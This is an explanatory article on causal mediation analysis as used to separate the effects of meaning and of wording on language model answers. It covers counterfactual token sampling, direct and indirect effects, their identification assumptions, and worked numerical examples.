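# Direct and indirect causal effects on a language model's answers

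## Meaning, wording and the causes of an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. It writes an answer by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Asked "What is 50 times 20?", a capable model will write "1000". That answer may depend partly on the numbers and the operation, and partly on the phrasing, since "What is ... times ...?" is a very common way to ask a multiplication question. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating such influences. It measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a variable in between. Psychologists, sociologists and epidemiologists have long used it. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models to find out which features of a question affect the answer and which parts of the network carry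 that influence.

### Two edits of one question

In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) edit the question "What is 50 times 20?" in two ways. One edit replaces a number with a placeholder, giving "What is MASK times 20?", which no longer has a correct numerical answer. The other replaces a filler word, giving "What MASK 50 times 20?" This reads badly, but its meaning is still clear and the correct answer is still 1000.

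If a model answers "What is 50 times 20?" correctly and "What MASK 50 times 20?" incorrectly, and nothing else differed between the two runs, the wording affected the answer. Earlier studies, reviewed by Han and colleagues, found that accuracy fell when researchers renamed the people in a problem or swapped blocks of code, and concluded that models rely mostly on surface patterns. That conclusion doesn't follow, as two hypothetical models show. One is a memoriser, which has learned to reply "1000" to anything ending in "times 20?". The other is a calculator, which multiplies properly but sometimes makes mistakes when a sentence is damaged. When the word "is" is masked, the memoriser still replies 1000 and the calculator occasionally fails, so a test of wording alone would rank the memoriser as the better reader. When the 50 is masked instead, the question has no answer, but the memoriser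 still replies 1000, while the calculator's reply changes.

Showing that a model ignores meaning requires changing the meaning and finding that the answer stays the same, which edits to the wording alone can't do. By Han and colleagues' definition, a model comprehends the questions it gets right if its answer differs from the original correct answer whenever the meaning changes, and matches it whenever the meaning stays the same, regardless of wording. Taken literally, this definition is too strict. "What is 10 times 100?" differs in meaning from the original question, but its correct answer is also 1000, so a perfect calculator would fail the test. The definition makes sense for edits that change the correct answer or leave the question without one, and the experiments aim for edits of that kind.

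### Deep structure and surface structure

The deep structure of a question, written d, is its core meaning, which determines the correct answer. In the example, it consists of the numbers 50 and 20 and the instruction to multiply them. The surface structure, written s, is the wording and format that present this meaning, such as the order of the words and the choice of "times" over "multiplied by". "How much is 20 multiplied by 50?" has a different surface structure but, for the purpose of getting the answer, the same deep structure. A surface change can even replace almost all the words and keep the same problem. For example, Han and colleagues take a school problem about a robe that needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, and rewrite it as "X = 2, Y = X/2, X + Y = ?".

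The terms "deep structure" and "surface structure" come from the linguistics of the 1960s, where they had a narrower meaning. Noam Chomsky (2013), in *Deep Structure, Surface Structure and Semantic Interpretation*, an essay that first appeared around 1971, describes a theory in which both are syntactic objects, roughly trees of phrases. A grammar derives the surface structure from the deep structure through transformations. Rules of pronunciation apply to the surface structure and rules of meaning to the deep structure. The usual example is "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat", which have different surface structures but the same or nearly the same deep structure. Chomsky thought that deep structure only partly determines what a sentence means and argued that surface structure contributes too, so even in linguistics "deep structure" was not a synonym for meaning.

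Han and colleagues cite that essay but use its vocabulary more loosely, to separate core semantics from presentation, and their method needs no grammar or trees. This looseness causes few problems in arithmetic, where one can point to the words that matter. It causes more in tasks without such key words, because there the test for the same deep structure is, in practice, whether the correct answer stays the same. One of their tasks asks whether one sentence follows from another. An original item reads "Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog", and the correct label is that it doesn't follow. The version meant to preserve deep structure reads "Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car." It has the same label but isn't a paraphrase. Meaning determines the correct answer, but texts with different meanings can share an answer, so an edit that preserves only the answer may change much more than the wording.

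Both structures belong to the question and would be the same if no model ever read it. Neurons (the individual numerical units of a network), attention heads (units that move information from one word position to another) and layers (the successive stages of the computation) are parts of the model. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers, not to the deep structure of a question, which may not be represented in the late layers or in any one place. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network contains anything corresponding to d at all. The same causal definitions apply to both the question and the model. A researcher can change a number in the question or a value in the twelfth layer, and in either case can ask how the answer would have differed.

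### What the model would have answered

A potential outcome is the answer the model would give under a stated condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Han and colleagues label the conditions with a variable T. The edit changes both meaning and wording when T = 1, and only the wording when T = 0. For the multiplication question, Y(1) is the answer to "What is MASK times 20?" and Y(0) is the answer to "What MASK 50 times 20?". The answer to the unedited question is the baseline.

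In medicine, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two potential outcomes is never observed. A language model seems much easier to study, since one can restart the program and run every version of the question. But most systems choose their words partly at random, so chance complicates the comparison.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the chance from the rest. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At step i the network turns the text so far into a list of probabilities, and a sampler then uses that list and some random noise to choose a token:

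D_i = f_D(S_{i−1})
T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)

S_{i−1} is the text so far, D_i the list of probabilities, U_i the noise and T_i the chosen token (different from the label T above). The program appends T_i to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end token. All the randomness is in U, so once the noise is fixed, the answer is a deterministic function of the text.

One way to build such a sampler is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the sampler draws a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the largest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. In a made-up example, the network reads the original question and gives "1000" a probability of 0.6 and "100" a probability of 0.4, and the random draws are 0.2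 and 0.9. The totals are ln 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 and ln 0.4 + 0.9 = −0.02, so the sampler picks "100", which is wrong. If rewording the question changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the draws stay the same, the totals become −0.02 and −0.71, and the sampler picks "1000". Because the draws were the same both times, the change in the answer is due to the rewording.

With fresh noise on each run, there is no such guarantee. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two independent runs of the same question disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even without an edit. Anyone who measures an effect by counting changed answers has to account for this. They can remove the noise by always taking the most probable token, measure how often answers change without an edit, or replay the noise. Chatzi and colleagues replay it by storing the state of the random-number generator at each step. *Gumbel Machine*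 (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It records the noise, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a version of the text that stays close to the original.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead infer noise that could have produced an existing text. Like Chatzi and colleagues, they point out that samplers with identical output probabilities can give different answers on replay, so what the model "would have written" in a single case depends partly on which sampler one assumes. The Gumbel sampler tends to favour the original answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that noise inferred from an observed token always raises that token's probability in the counterfactual run. An edit could therefore appear to have less effect under replay than with fresh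 draws.

### Equations, interventions and confounders

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. *Caliper* (2026) gives the standard form as four ingredients: the variables under study, the noise variables, the equations, and a probability distribution for the noise. The sampler equations above are one example. For the multiplication question as a whole, one can take the causal graph of Han and colleagues, add the sampling noise and write

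d = f_d(x)
s = f_s(x)
Y = f_Y(d, s, U)

where x is the text of the question and Y the model's answer. The last equation stands for the entire network together with its sampler. The arrows from text to meaning may look backwards, since a person normally begins with something to ask and then finds words for it. But an experimenter can't reach into a question and adjust its meaning directly. Every edit has to go through the text, and Han and colleagues accordingly treat d and s as hidden variables that nobody can observe or set by themselves.

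An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes decide it. In the equations, one deletes the line for that variable and writes the chosen value in its place. Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x), after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also sorted causal questions into three levels. An example of each, for the choice between "times" and "multiplied by":

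- Association: among the sums that people happen to phrase with "times", how often is the model right?
- Intervention: if a researcher rephrased every sum with "times", how often would the model be right?
- Counterfactual: the model has just answered "100" to a sum phrased with "multiplied by". Would it have answered "1000" to the "times" version, with the same noise?

The answers to the association and intervention questions can differ because of confounders, which are variables that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose people write "What is 50 times 20?" for easy problems and "Compute the product of 4,871 and 9,236" for hard ones. The model will then do better on "times" questions even if the phrasing has no effect on it, because the size of the numbers affects both the phrasing and the errors. Rewording the same problem removes this confounder because the numbers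 stay the same.

Han and colleagues state that no confounder affects both the edit and the change in the answer. This is easy to accept because the researchers choose the edit. They also assume that their graph contains every variable that matters, so that nothing outside it distorts the relation between wording and answer. This is harder to accept because nobody in these experiments sets the wording independently of the meaning, so the claim depends on the graph being right rather than on anything the experimenters did.

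### Mediators and the total effect

Masking the 50 removes a number and leaves a strange placeholder in the middle of the sentence. A model might change its answer because it has nothing to multiply, because the sentence now looks odd, or both. The surface structure is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome, because the edit changes the wording and the wording changes the answer. Strictly speaking, the deep structure d is also a mediator, since the text acts through it too. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call the route through d "direct" because it is the one they want to measure.

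Parts of the model can be mediators too. Ravfogel and colleagues include a variable in their structural model for the network's internal state, the list of numbers it computes from the text at each step. This state comes between the text and the next token, and a researcher can overwrite it. One could run "What is 50 times 20?", swap in an internal state from "What is 30 times 20?" partway through, and check whether the answer becomes 600. The researcher would change only the internal state, leaving the question's deep and surface structure as they were.

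The total effect of a cause is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream responds. For the mask over the 50, this means comparing the answer to the original question with the answer to "What is MASK times 20?". The mask removes the number and makes the sentence odd, and every layer computes from the new text. Answers are often strings of words, which can't be subtracted, so Han and colleagues score a changed answer as 1 and an unchanged one as 0 and average over many questions. If 90 out of 100 answers changed, the total effect would be 0.9. Separating how much of that 0.9 comes from the missing number and how much from the odd-looking sentence requires direct and indirect effects, which can be defined in more than one way.

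## How direct and indirect effects are defined

The problem of dividing a total effect into parts predates language models. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses this case to explain why researchers want the direct effect separately. The pill's total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances. The direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship, so researchers can expect to find it in other populations.

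According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, most epidemiologic papers discussed the direct and indirect effects of time-varying exposures informally, and no mathematical definitions existed until the epidemiologist and statistician James Robins supplied a counterfactual model in 1986. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, then addressed how to separate an exposure's direct effects from those relayed through an intermediate variable. They also introduced the names "pure" and "total" for the different versions of each effect. Pearl gave definitions of the same kind within structural causal models and called his versions "natural".

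### Outcomes with two arguments

Direct and indirect effects are defined using a potential outcome that depends on both the cause and the mediator. Let A be the cause, with values 0 and 1. M(a) is the value the mediator takes when A = a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when A = a and the mediator is set to m. Replacing m with M(a′) gives Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome when the cause has the value a but the mediator has the value it would take under a′. If a and a′ are equal, this is the ordinary potential outcome, so Y(1, M(1)) = Y(1). If they differ, it is a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines one value of the cause with the value the mediator would take under the other.

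For the multiplication question, A is the label T (0 for "What MASK 50 times 20?", 1 for "What is MASK times 20?"), M is the surface structure, and Y is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Y(0, M(1)) is the outcome for a question that still asks for 50 times 20 but has the surface structure of "What is MASK times 20?". It is hard to say what that question would look like, but the definitions require only that the outcome make sense as a hypothetical, not that anyone can compute it.

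The total effect, averaged over questions (E stands for the average), is

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Here A = 0 is already an edit, so this formula compares two edited questions with each other. Neither of them is the original.

### Fixing the mediator at one value

The simplest direct effect holds the mediator at the same value m for everybody while the cause changes:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

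The controlled direct effect is the effect of a treatment when an intermediate variable is held at the same value for everyone. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. A researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin, or none, and compare treated with untreated patients. For a language model, the equivalent would be to put every problem into one fixed wording and then change the meaning.

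The controlled direct effect can differ for each value of m. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no effect on this patient when aspirin is fixed at zero, but it does have an effect when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose. A researcher therefore has to choose m to suit the purpose. For example, doctors deciding whether to tell patients to take aspirin during treatment need the effect at both levels.

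There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the path that runs through it and leaves the direct one, but no variable can be held fixed to block only the direct path. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect can give a meaningless result. Suppose some wording is so garbled that it changes the model's answer whatever the question means. The controlled direct effect at that wording is zero, because changing the meaning makes no further difference. Subtracting zero leaves the whole total effect attributed to wording, even for a model that responds mostly to meaning under any normal phrasing.

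### Letting the mediator take its own value

The alternative is to leave the mediator at the value it would have had anyway, which may differ from one patient or question to the next. Since the cause has two values, the mediator has two such values, M(0) and M(1), and this gives two direct effects and two indirect ones:

- Pure direct effect: PDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- Total direct effect: TDE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))]
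- Pure indirect effect: PIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- Total indirect effect: TIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

A direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause goes from 0 to 1 and the mediator stays fixed. The pure version fixes the mediator at M(0), its value before the cause changes, and the total version fixes it at M(1), its value after. An indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the mediator goes from M(0) to M(1) and the cause stays fixed, at 0 in the pure version and at 1 in the total version. Pearl's natural direct effect is the pure direct effect (PDE), and his natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

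Pearl illustrates the pure effects with discrimination in hiring, where the cause is an applicant's sex, the mediator is their qualifications and the outcome is the employer's decision. The pure direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, but the men's qualifications stayed the same. The pure indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men. Discrimination lawsuits concern the direct effect. Pearl quotes a court ruling in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

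These effects also help with practical questions that the controlled effect can't address. For example, a manufacturer might want to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for the headaches they would have had without the drug, in amounts that vary from person to person. The pure direct effect matches this situation because it sets each patient's aspirin to the amount they would have taken without treatment, while the controlled effect gives everyone the same dose.

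### Two ways to split the same total

The following rates of changed answers are invented but plausible for a model that responds to both meaning and wording. The wording s0 = M(0) goes with the wording-only edit, and s1 = M(1) goes with the edit to meaning.

| | Wording s0 | Wording s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept (0) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Meaning changed (1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The total effect is the difference between the bottom right and top left cells, 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. There are two ways to get from one cell to the other. One can change the wording first and then the meaning, which means passing through the top right cell. In symbols, this adds and subtracts Y(0, M(1)):

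TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = TDE + PIE

With the numbers from the table, 0.85 = 0.65 + 0.20. Or one can change the meaning first and then the wording, passing through the bottom left cell:

TE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = PDE + TIE

The total now splits as 0.85 = 0.50 + 0.35. Both splits are exact and use the same four rates, but the effect of meaning is 76% of the total in the first and 59% in the second.

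The difference between them is the interaction between meaning and wording:

TDE − PDE = TIE − PIE = 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.15

Changing the meaning raises the rate by 0.50 under the wording s0 and by 0.65 under s1. The difference, 0.15, is the interaction. When the interaction is zero, the total and pure versions of each effect are equal, and the order of the changes doesn't matter. Otherwise, one can also report the total effect as the sum of a pure direct effect of 0.50, a pure indirect effect of 0.20 and the interaction of 0.15. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) uses the same approach for a longer chain of variables. It adds and subtracts cross-world terms to isolate the total direct effect, then subtracts the pure direct effect from it to get the interaction.

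These rates could come from 100 questions of five kinds. For 10 of them, the answer changes in all four cells. For 50, it changes only if the meaning changes, whatever the wording. For 20, it changes only if the wording is s1, whatever the meaning. For 15, it changes only if the meaning changes and the wording is s1. For the remaining 5, it never changes. The 15 questions that need both changes are the interaction, and there is no fact about which change was responsible for them. The split into TDE and PIE counts them under meaning, and the split into PDE and TIE counts them under wording.

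Pearl gives a medical example of the same type, in which a patient recovers only with both a drug and aspirin, and takes aspirin only when given the drug. The total effect is 1. The pure direct effect is 0 because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment, and the drug alone does nothing. The pure indirect effect is also 0 because aspirin alone does nothing. The two pure effects therefore add up to 0 even though the treatment cured the patient, while the total direct and total indirect effects add up to 2.

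Individual questions can also differ in ways that the average interaction doesn't show. Some may be of the opposite type, where either change alone alters the answer and making both adds nothing. Each of these contributes −1 to the interaction. The table would be the same with 25 questions that need both changes, 10 where either is enough, 40 that depend only on meaning and 10 that depend only on wording. Likewise, an interaction of zero could mean that no question combines the two influences, or that many do and their contributions cancel out.

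### Where the interaction comes from

*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) examines the interaction in a linear model with a product term. Leaving out the noise and the constant in the outcome equation, and with simplified letters, the model is

M = α + γA
Y = δA + βM + θAM

where γ is how far the cause moves the mediator and θ is the strength of the interaction. Substituting the values of A and M into the definitions gives

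- PDE = δ + θα
- TDE = δ + θα + θγ
- PIE = βγ
- TIE = βγ + θγ

Both decompositions add up to δ + θα + βγ + θγ, but they differ in whether θγ counts as part of the direct or the indirect effect. The invented table fits this model if the wording is coded as 0 or 1 and α = 0, γ = 1, δ = 0.50, β = 0.20 and θ = 0.15.

*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* points out that the total direct effect contains γ, so its size depends on how strongly the cause moves the mediator. In a language model experiment, a placeholder that damages the wording more could therefore raise the total direct effect of meaning, even if the model handled meaning in exactly the same way. The pure direct effect doesn't depend on γ in this causal model, although it still depends on the starting wording through α.

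Pearl uses only the two pure effects. By his theorem, the total effect of going from 0 to 1 equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0. In the table, the reverse direct effect keeps the wording at s1 and restores the meaning, so it is 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65. Subtracting it from the indirect effect of 0.20 gives the total effect, 0.85. The reverse direct effect with its sign changed is the total direct effect. In a linear model without a product term, undoing a change has exactly the opposite effect to making it, and only then does Pearl recover the familiar rule that the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.

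Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, gave models pairs of sentences such as "Mia and Lin laughed" and "Mia laughed", where the second follows from the first. They then replaced the verb phrase with one like "pushed a rock", which two people may do jointly, so that the second sentence no longer has to follow. They used neurons inside the model as mediators and paired the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect, which always add up to the total effect. They note that Vig and colleagues, who introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models in 2020 in work on gender bias, instead paired the pure direct effect with the pure indirect effect. Those two are guaranteed to add up to the total only for linear models, and neural networks aren't linear. In the invented table, the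 two pure effects add up to 0.70, which is 0.15 less than the total.

Ban and colleagues also changed the scale from the differences used by Vig and colleagues to log odds ratios. They divided the odds that the model rejects the inference under one condition by the odds under another, and took the logarithm. The parts add up because of how the effects are paired, so they would add up with plain differences too. But the scale does affect the size of the parts. For the four invented rates, the log odds ratios give a total effect of 5.14, with a pure direct effect of 2.60 and a total indirect effect of 2.54. The direct share is now 51%, compared with 59% for the same split measured in rates. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the bottom right cell were 0.80 instead of 0.95, the interaction would be zero in the rates but −0.37 in the log odds. A claim that a given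 share of an answer is due to meaning is therefore incomplete without both the decomposition and the scale.

### Meaning and wording as parallel mediators

Han and colleagues apply this framework with T as the cause and the surface structure s as the mediator, but their causal graph differs from the usual one. In the usual graph, the cause has one arrow to the mediator and another straight to the outcome, and the direct effect is whatever travels along the second arrow. Han and colleagues draw no arrow from the text x to the answer Y. Everything goes through one of two paths:

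x → d → Y
x → s → Y

They call the effect along the path through d the direct causal effect (DCE) and the effect along the path through s the indirect causal effect (ICE). This variant is known as a parallel multiple mediator model. They argue that the established methods apply to it because the total effect still divides between two paths.

The arithmetic carries over, but "direct" has a different meaning. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* uses it for the effect that bypasses both mediators. In this graph, that effect is zero, because the text affects the answer only through d and s. Han and colleagues measure something closer to what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the effect that a cause transmits along chosen paths while the others stay inactive. But Pearl keeps the inactive paths at their starting values, so his effect through d, going from T = 0 to T = 1, would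 be the pure direct effect, which is 0.50 in the invented table. Han and colleagues hold the wording at its value after the change, which gives 0.65.

This choice matters more in their graph than in the usual one because their graph is symmetrical. Swapping d (meaning) and s (wording) leaves it looking the same, so nothing in it determines which path to call direct. Under their convention, meaning gets 0.65 and wording 0.20, a ratio of more than three to one. If we called the path through wording direct and applied the same formulas, meaning would get 0.50 and wording 0.35, a ratio of less than one and a half to one. The results differ because the convention credits the whole interaction to meaning. That is defensible when the aim is to find out how much changing the meaning matters once the wording has changed, but it favors meaning in a comparison of the two influences whenever the interaction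 is positive.

Calling the mediators parallel also implies that neither causes the other. Han and colleagues draw no arrow from d to s, yet they write that changes in d inevitably affect s. This is consistent if both structures are determined from the text, because an edit that changes the meaning must also change some words. If meaning comes before the words, as it does for a writer, part of its effect passes through them. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* covers this case by letting the second mediator depend on the first, which divides the total effect into more than two terms.

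### The equation for the direct causal effect

In their main text, Han and colleagues define the direct causal effect in what they number equation 3:

DCE = E[Y(T=1, s(T=1)) − Y_origin] − E[Y(T=0, s(T=1)) − Y_origin]

Y_origin is the answer to the unedited question, and s(T=1) is the wording produced by the edit to meaning. The first average is the total effect, and the second is the indirect causal effect. The indirect effect compares the original answer with the answer to a question that has the new wording but the old meaning. Subtracting the second average from the first is supposed to leave the effect of the meaning.

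Y_origin appears in both averages and cancels, leaving E[Y(T=1, s(T=1)) − Y(T=0, s(T=1))]. This is the total direct effect. Han and colleagues also use that name in the appendix, but there they apply it to the approximation they actually compute. They justify the choice by saying that a change in d always changes s, so under T = 1 one can hold the wording only at s(T=1), not at s(T=0). That is a good reason to avoid the pure direct effect, which needs a question with the new meaning in the wording s(T=0). But the total direct effect needs a question with the old meaning in the wording s(T=1), and no ordinary edit produces that either.

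The appendix also uses a different baseline. There, the total effect is the difference between T = 1 and T = 0, as in the general formulas, and the unedited question is not used. The main text measures everything from the unedited question, so three wordings are involved: the original, the one with "is" masked and the one with the 50 masked. If repeating the original question always gives the same answer, its rate of changed answers is zero, and the invented table gives the following values.

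| | Measured from the unedited question (main text) | Measured from T = 0 (appendix) |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Indirect effect | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Direct effect | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The direct effect is the same in both columns because the baseline cancels. The total and indirect effects each differ by 0.10, the rate at which the wording-only edit changes answers. The appendix equates the indirect causal effect with the pure indirect effect, which is correct only if the wording-only edit never changes an answer. The main text's indirect effect compares intact wording with damaged wording, while the appendix's compares two kinds of damage. If masking "is" were exactly as disruptive as masking the 50, apart from the lost meaning, the pure indirect effect would be zero, but the main text's indirect effect would still include every answer that changed because the sentence looked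 odd. The direct effect is 68% of the total in the main text's version and 76% in the appendix's.

With either baseline, the direct effect of 0.65 depends on the 0.30 in the top right cell. To observe that rate, a researcher would have to give the model a question that still means 50 times 20 but hides the 50 behind a placeholder.

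## Why the direct effect is not identified without assumptions

An effect is identified when the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one value it could have. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) call an effect identified if it can be written as a known function of the distribution of the observed data. More data reduce the error that comes from having seen only some of the questions, but if two values of an effect fit the same distribution, even an infinite sample can't show which is correct.

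A randomized experiment identifies the total effect, because the average outcome in the treated group estimates E[Y(1)] and the average in the untreated group estimates E[Y(0)]. The total direct effect, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))], also includes the cross-world counterfactual Y(0, M(1)), which we observe in neither group. The data might still determine the average of this counterfactual indirectly, so proving that the total direct effect is not identified requires two causal models that produce the same data in every experiment but have different total direct effects.

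### Two models with identical data

Let U and W be independent fair coins that come up 0 or 1. Both models use these equations:

M(1) = U
M(0) = W
Y(1, m) = 1
Y(0, m) = m XOR V

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. In the first model, V = U. In the second, V is a third fair coin, independent of the other two. In a toy version of the question experiments, A = 1 means that the question's meaning changed, M is one of two wordings, and Y = 1 means that the answer changed. The answer always changes when the meaning does. When the meaning stays the same, the answer changes if the wording differs from V, a hidden property of the question.

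A researcher can set the cause and watch what follows, or set both the cause and the mediator.

| Experiment | Result in both models |
|---|---|
| Set A = 1 | M is a fair coin, Y is always 1 |
| Set A = 0 | M and Y are independent fair coins |
| Set A = 1 and M = m | Y is always 1 |
| Set A = 0 and M = m | Y is a fair coin |

Only the second row takes some checking. In the first model, setting A = 0 gives M = W and Y = W XOR U. U is a fair coin independent of W, so Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of W. In the second model, V takes the place of U and the result is the same. Recording the mediator's natural value before overriding it wouldn't help, because that value is W when A = 0, and V is independent of W in both models.

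The total direct effect is 1 − E[U XOR V]. In the first model, U XOR U is always 0, so the effect is 1. In the second, U XOR V is a fair coin, so the effect is 0.5. The total effect is 0.5 in both, which leaves a pure indirect effect of −0.5 in the first model and 0 in the second. Even with unlimited data, a researcher couldn't tell whether the wording cancels half of the meaning's effect or has no effect on average. The pure direct effect is 0.5 in both models, because the answer always changes when A = 1, regardless of the wording M(0). If the labels 0 and 1 of the cause were swapped, the pure direct effect would be the unidentified one instead.

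In the first model, the coin U determines the mediator in one condition and influences the outcome in the other. No unit is ever in both conditions, so the link never appears in the data. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a medical example in which the cause is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that damages knee joints and makes surgical scars heal badly. In patients without surgery, the gene slows their walking. In patients with surgery, it can't affect the artificial joint, but the scarring lowers their quality of life. Within either group, the gene affects only one of the two variables, so it causes no confounding that a researcher could observe. Andrews and Didelez call it a cross-world confounder. They know of no gene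 with all these properties, though studies have found genetic influences on both walking speed and scarring. A computer program could contain the same kind of link if it used the same random draw for the mediator in one condition and for the outcome in the other.

### Consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proves that the direct and indirect effects are identified under assumptions that researchers now often cite. X stands for characteristics measured before the treatment, such as the size of the numbers in a multiplication question.

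Consistency means that the observed values are the potential values for whatever condition occurred. If A = a, then M = M(a), and if also M = m, then Y = Y(a, m). The cross-world term needs its own version of consistency, which is that if M(1) = m, then Y(0, M(1)) = Y(0, m). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) treats this as a different category of assumption because it connects two hypothetical quantities to each other rather than to an observation. Imai and colleagues point out that the assumption would fail if the outcome responded differently to a mediator value assigned by a researcher than to the same value occurring naturally.

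Positivity requires that every needed combination of cause and mediator can occur. Both treatments must have a chance above zero for every X, and every relevant mediator value must have a chance above zero under both treatments:

P(A = a | X) > 0
P(M = m | A = a, X) > 0

Sequential ignorability consists of two independence conditions, which must hold for all values of a, a′ and m (⊥ means "is independent of"):

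{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X
Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X

Randomizing the treatment guarantees the first condition. The second requires that, among units with the same treatment and the same X, the mediator is unrelated to how the unit would respond. Imai and colleagues use an experiment from political psychology to illustrate how this can fail. Researchers randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order version rated public order as more important (5.43 on average, against 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan (2.59 against 3.13, a difference that could be due to chance). Randomization makes both comparisons fair. But it doesn't show that concern for public order reduced tolerance, because the researchers couldn't randomize the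 students' attitudes, and a student's political ideology may affect both that concern and tolerance.

The assumptions allow one to compute the missing average. Leaving out X to keep the notation short, the first step splits the average by the value of M(1):

E[Y(0, M(1))] = Σ_m E[Y(0, m) | M(1) = m] · P(M(1) = m)

The first factor still combines the two conditions. It can be replaced step by step:

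E[Y(0, m) | M(1) = m]
= E[Y(0, m) | M(1) = m, A = 1] (first condition)
= E[Y(0, m) | A = 1] (second condition, with a = 1 and a′ = 0)
= E[Y(0, m) | A = 0] (first condition)
= E[Y(0, m) | M(0) = m, A = 0] (second condition, with a = a′ = 0)
= E[Y | M = m, A = 0] (consistency)

Only observable quantities remain. Positivity ensures that the last average exists, since there must be some units with A = 0 and M = m. Subtracting the result from E[Y(1)] gives the mediation formula for the total direct effect:

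TDE = Σ_m {E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]} · P(M = m | A = 1)

To calculate the total direct effect, one compares the two treatments at each value of the mediator and weights each difference by how common that value is under treatment. Suppose the wording of an edited question is either plain or odd, and edits to the meaning leave it odd 80% of the time. With the invented rates from the earlier table (plain for s0, odd for s1), changing the meaning raises the rate of changed answers by 0.50 under plain wording and by 0.65 under odd wording. The total direct effect is then 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.62.

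The formula gives 0.5 for both coin models, which is correct only for the second, and we cannot tell from the data which model applies. In the first model, the derivation fails at the line that uses the second condition with a = 1 and a′ = 0, because Y(0, m) depends on U, which equals M(1).

Imai and colleagues say the second condition means that the mediator is effectively assigned at random, given the treatment and X. This description makes the condition sound weaker than it is. In the first coin model, the mediator is a coin toss in both treatment groups, and the condition still fails. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) makes the general point that researchers can enforce the first condition by randomizing, but not the second.

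The second condition must also hold without adjusting for anything that the treatment affects. In the knee example, if bad scars slowed people's walking as well as lowering their quality of life, scarring would be an intermediate confounder, meaning a variable that the treatment affects and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Even with perfect measurements of the scars, the direct and indirect effects would generally not be identified, because Y(0, M(1)) would depend on a person's scarring under both treatment and control.

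### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

*Cross-world* independence is the assumption that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) even when a and a′ differ. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions, because it relates quantities from mutually exclusive hypothetical worlds. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that one experiment can show how the outcome is distributed when researchers set A = 0 and M = m, and another can show how the mediator is distributed when they set A = 1. Combining the two results into an average for Y(0, M(1)) requires cross-world independence.

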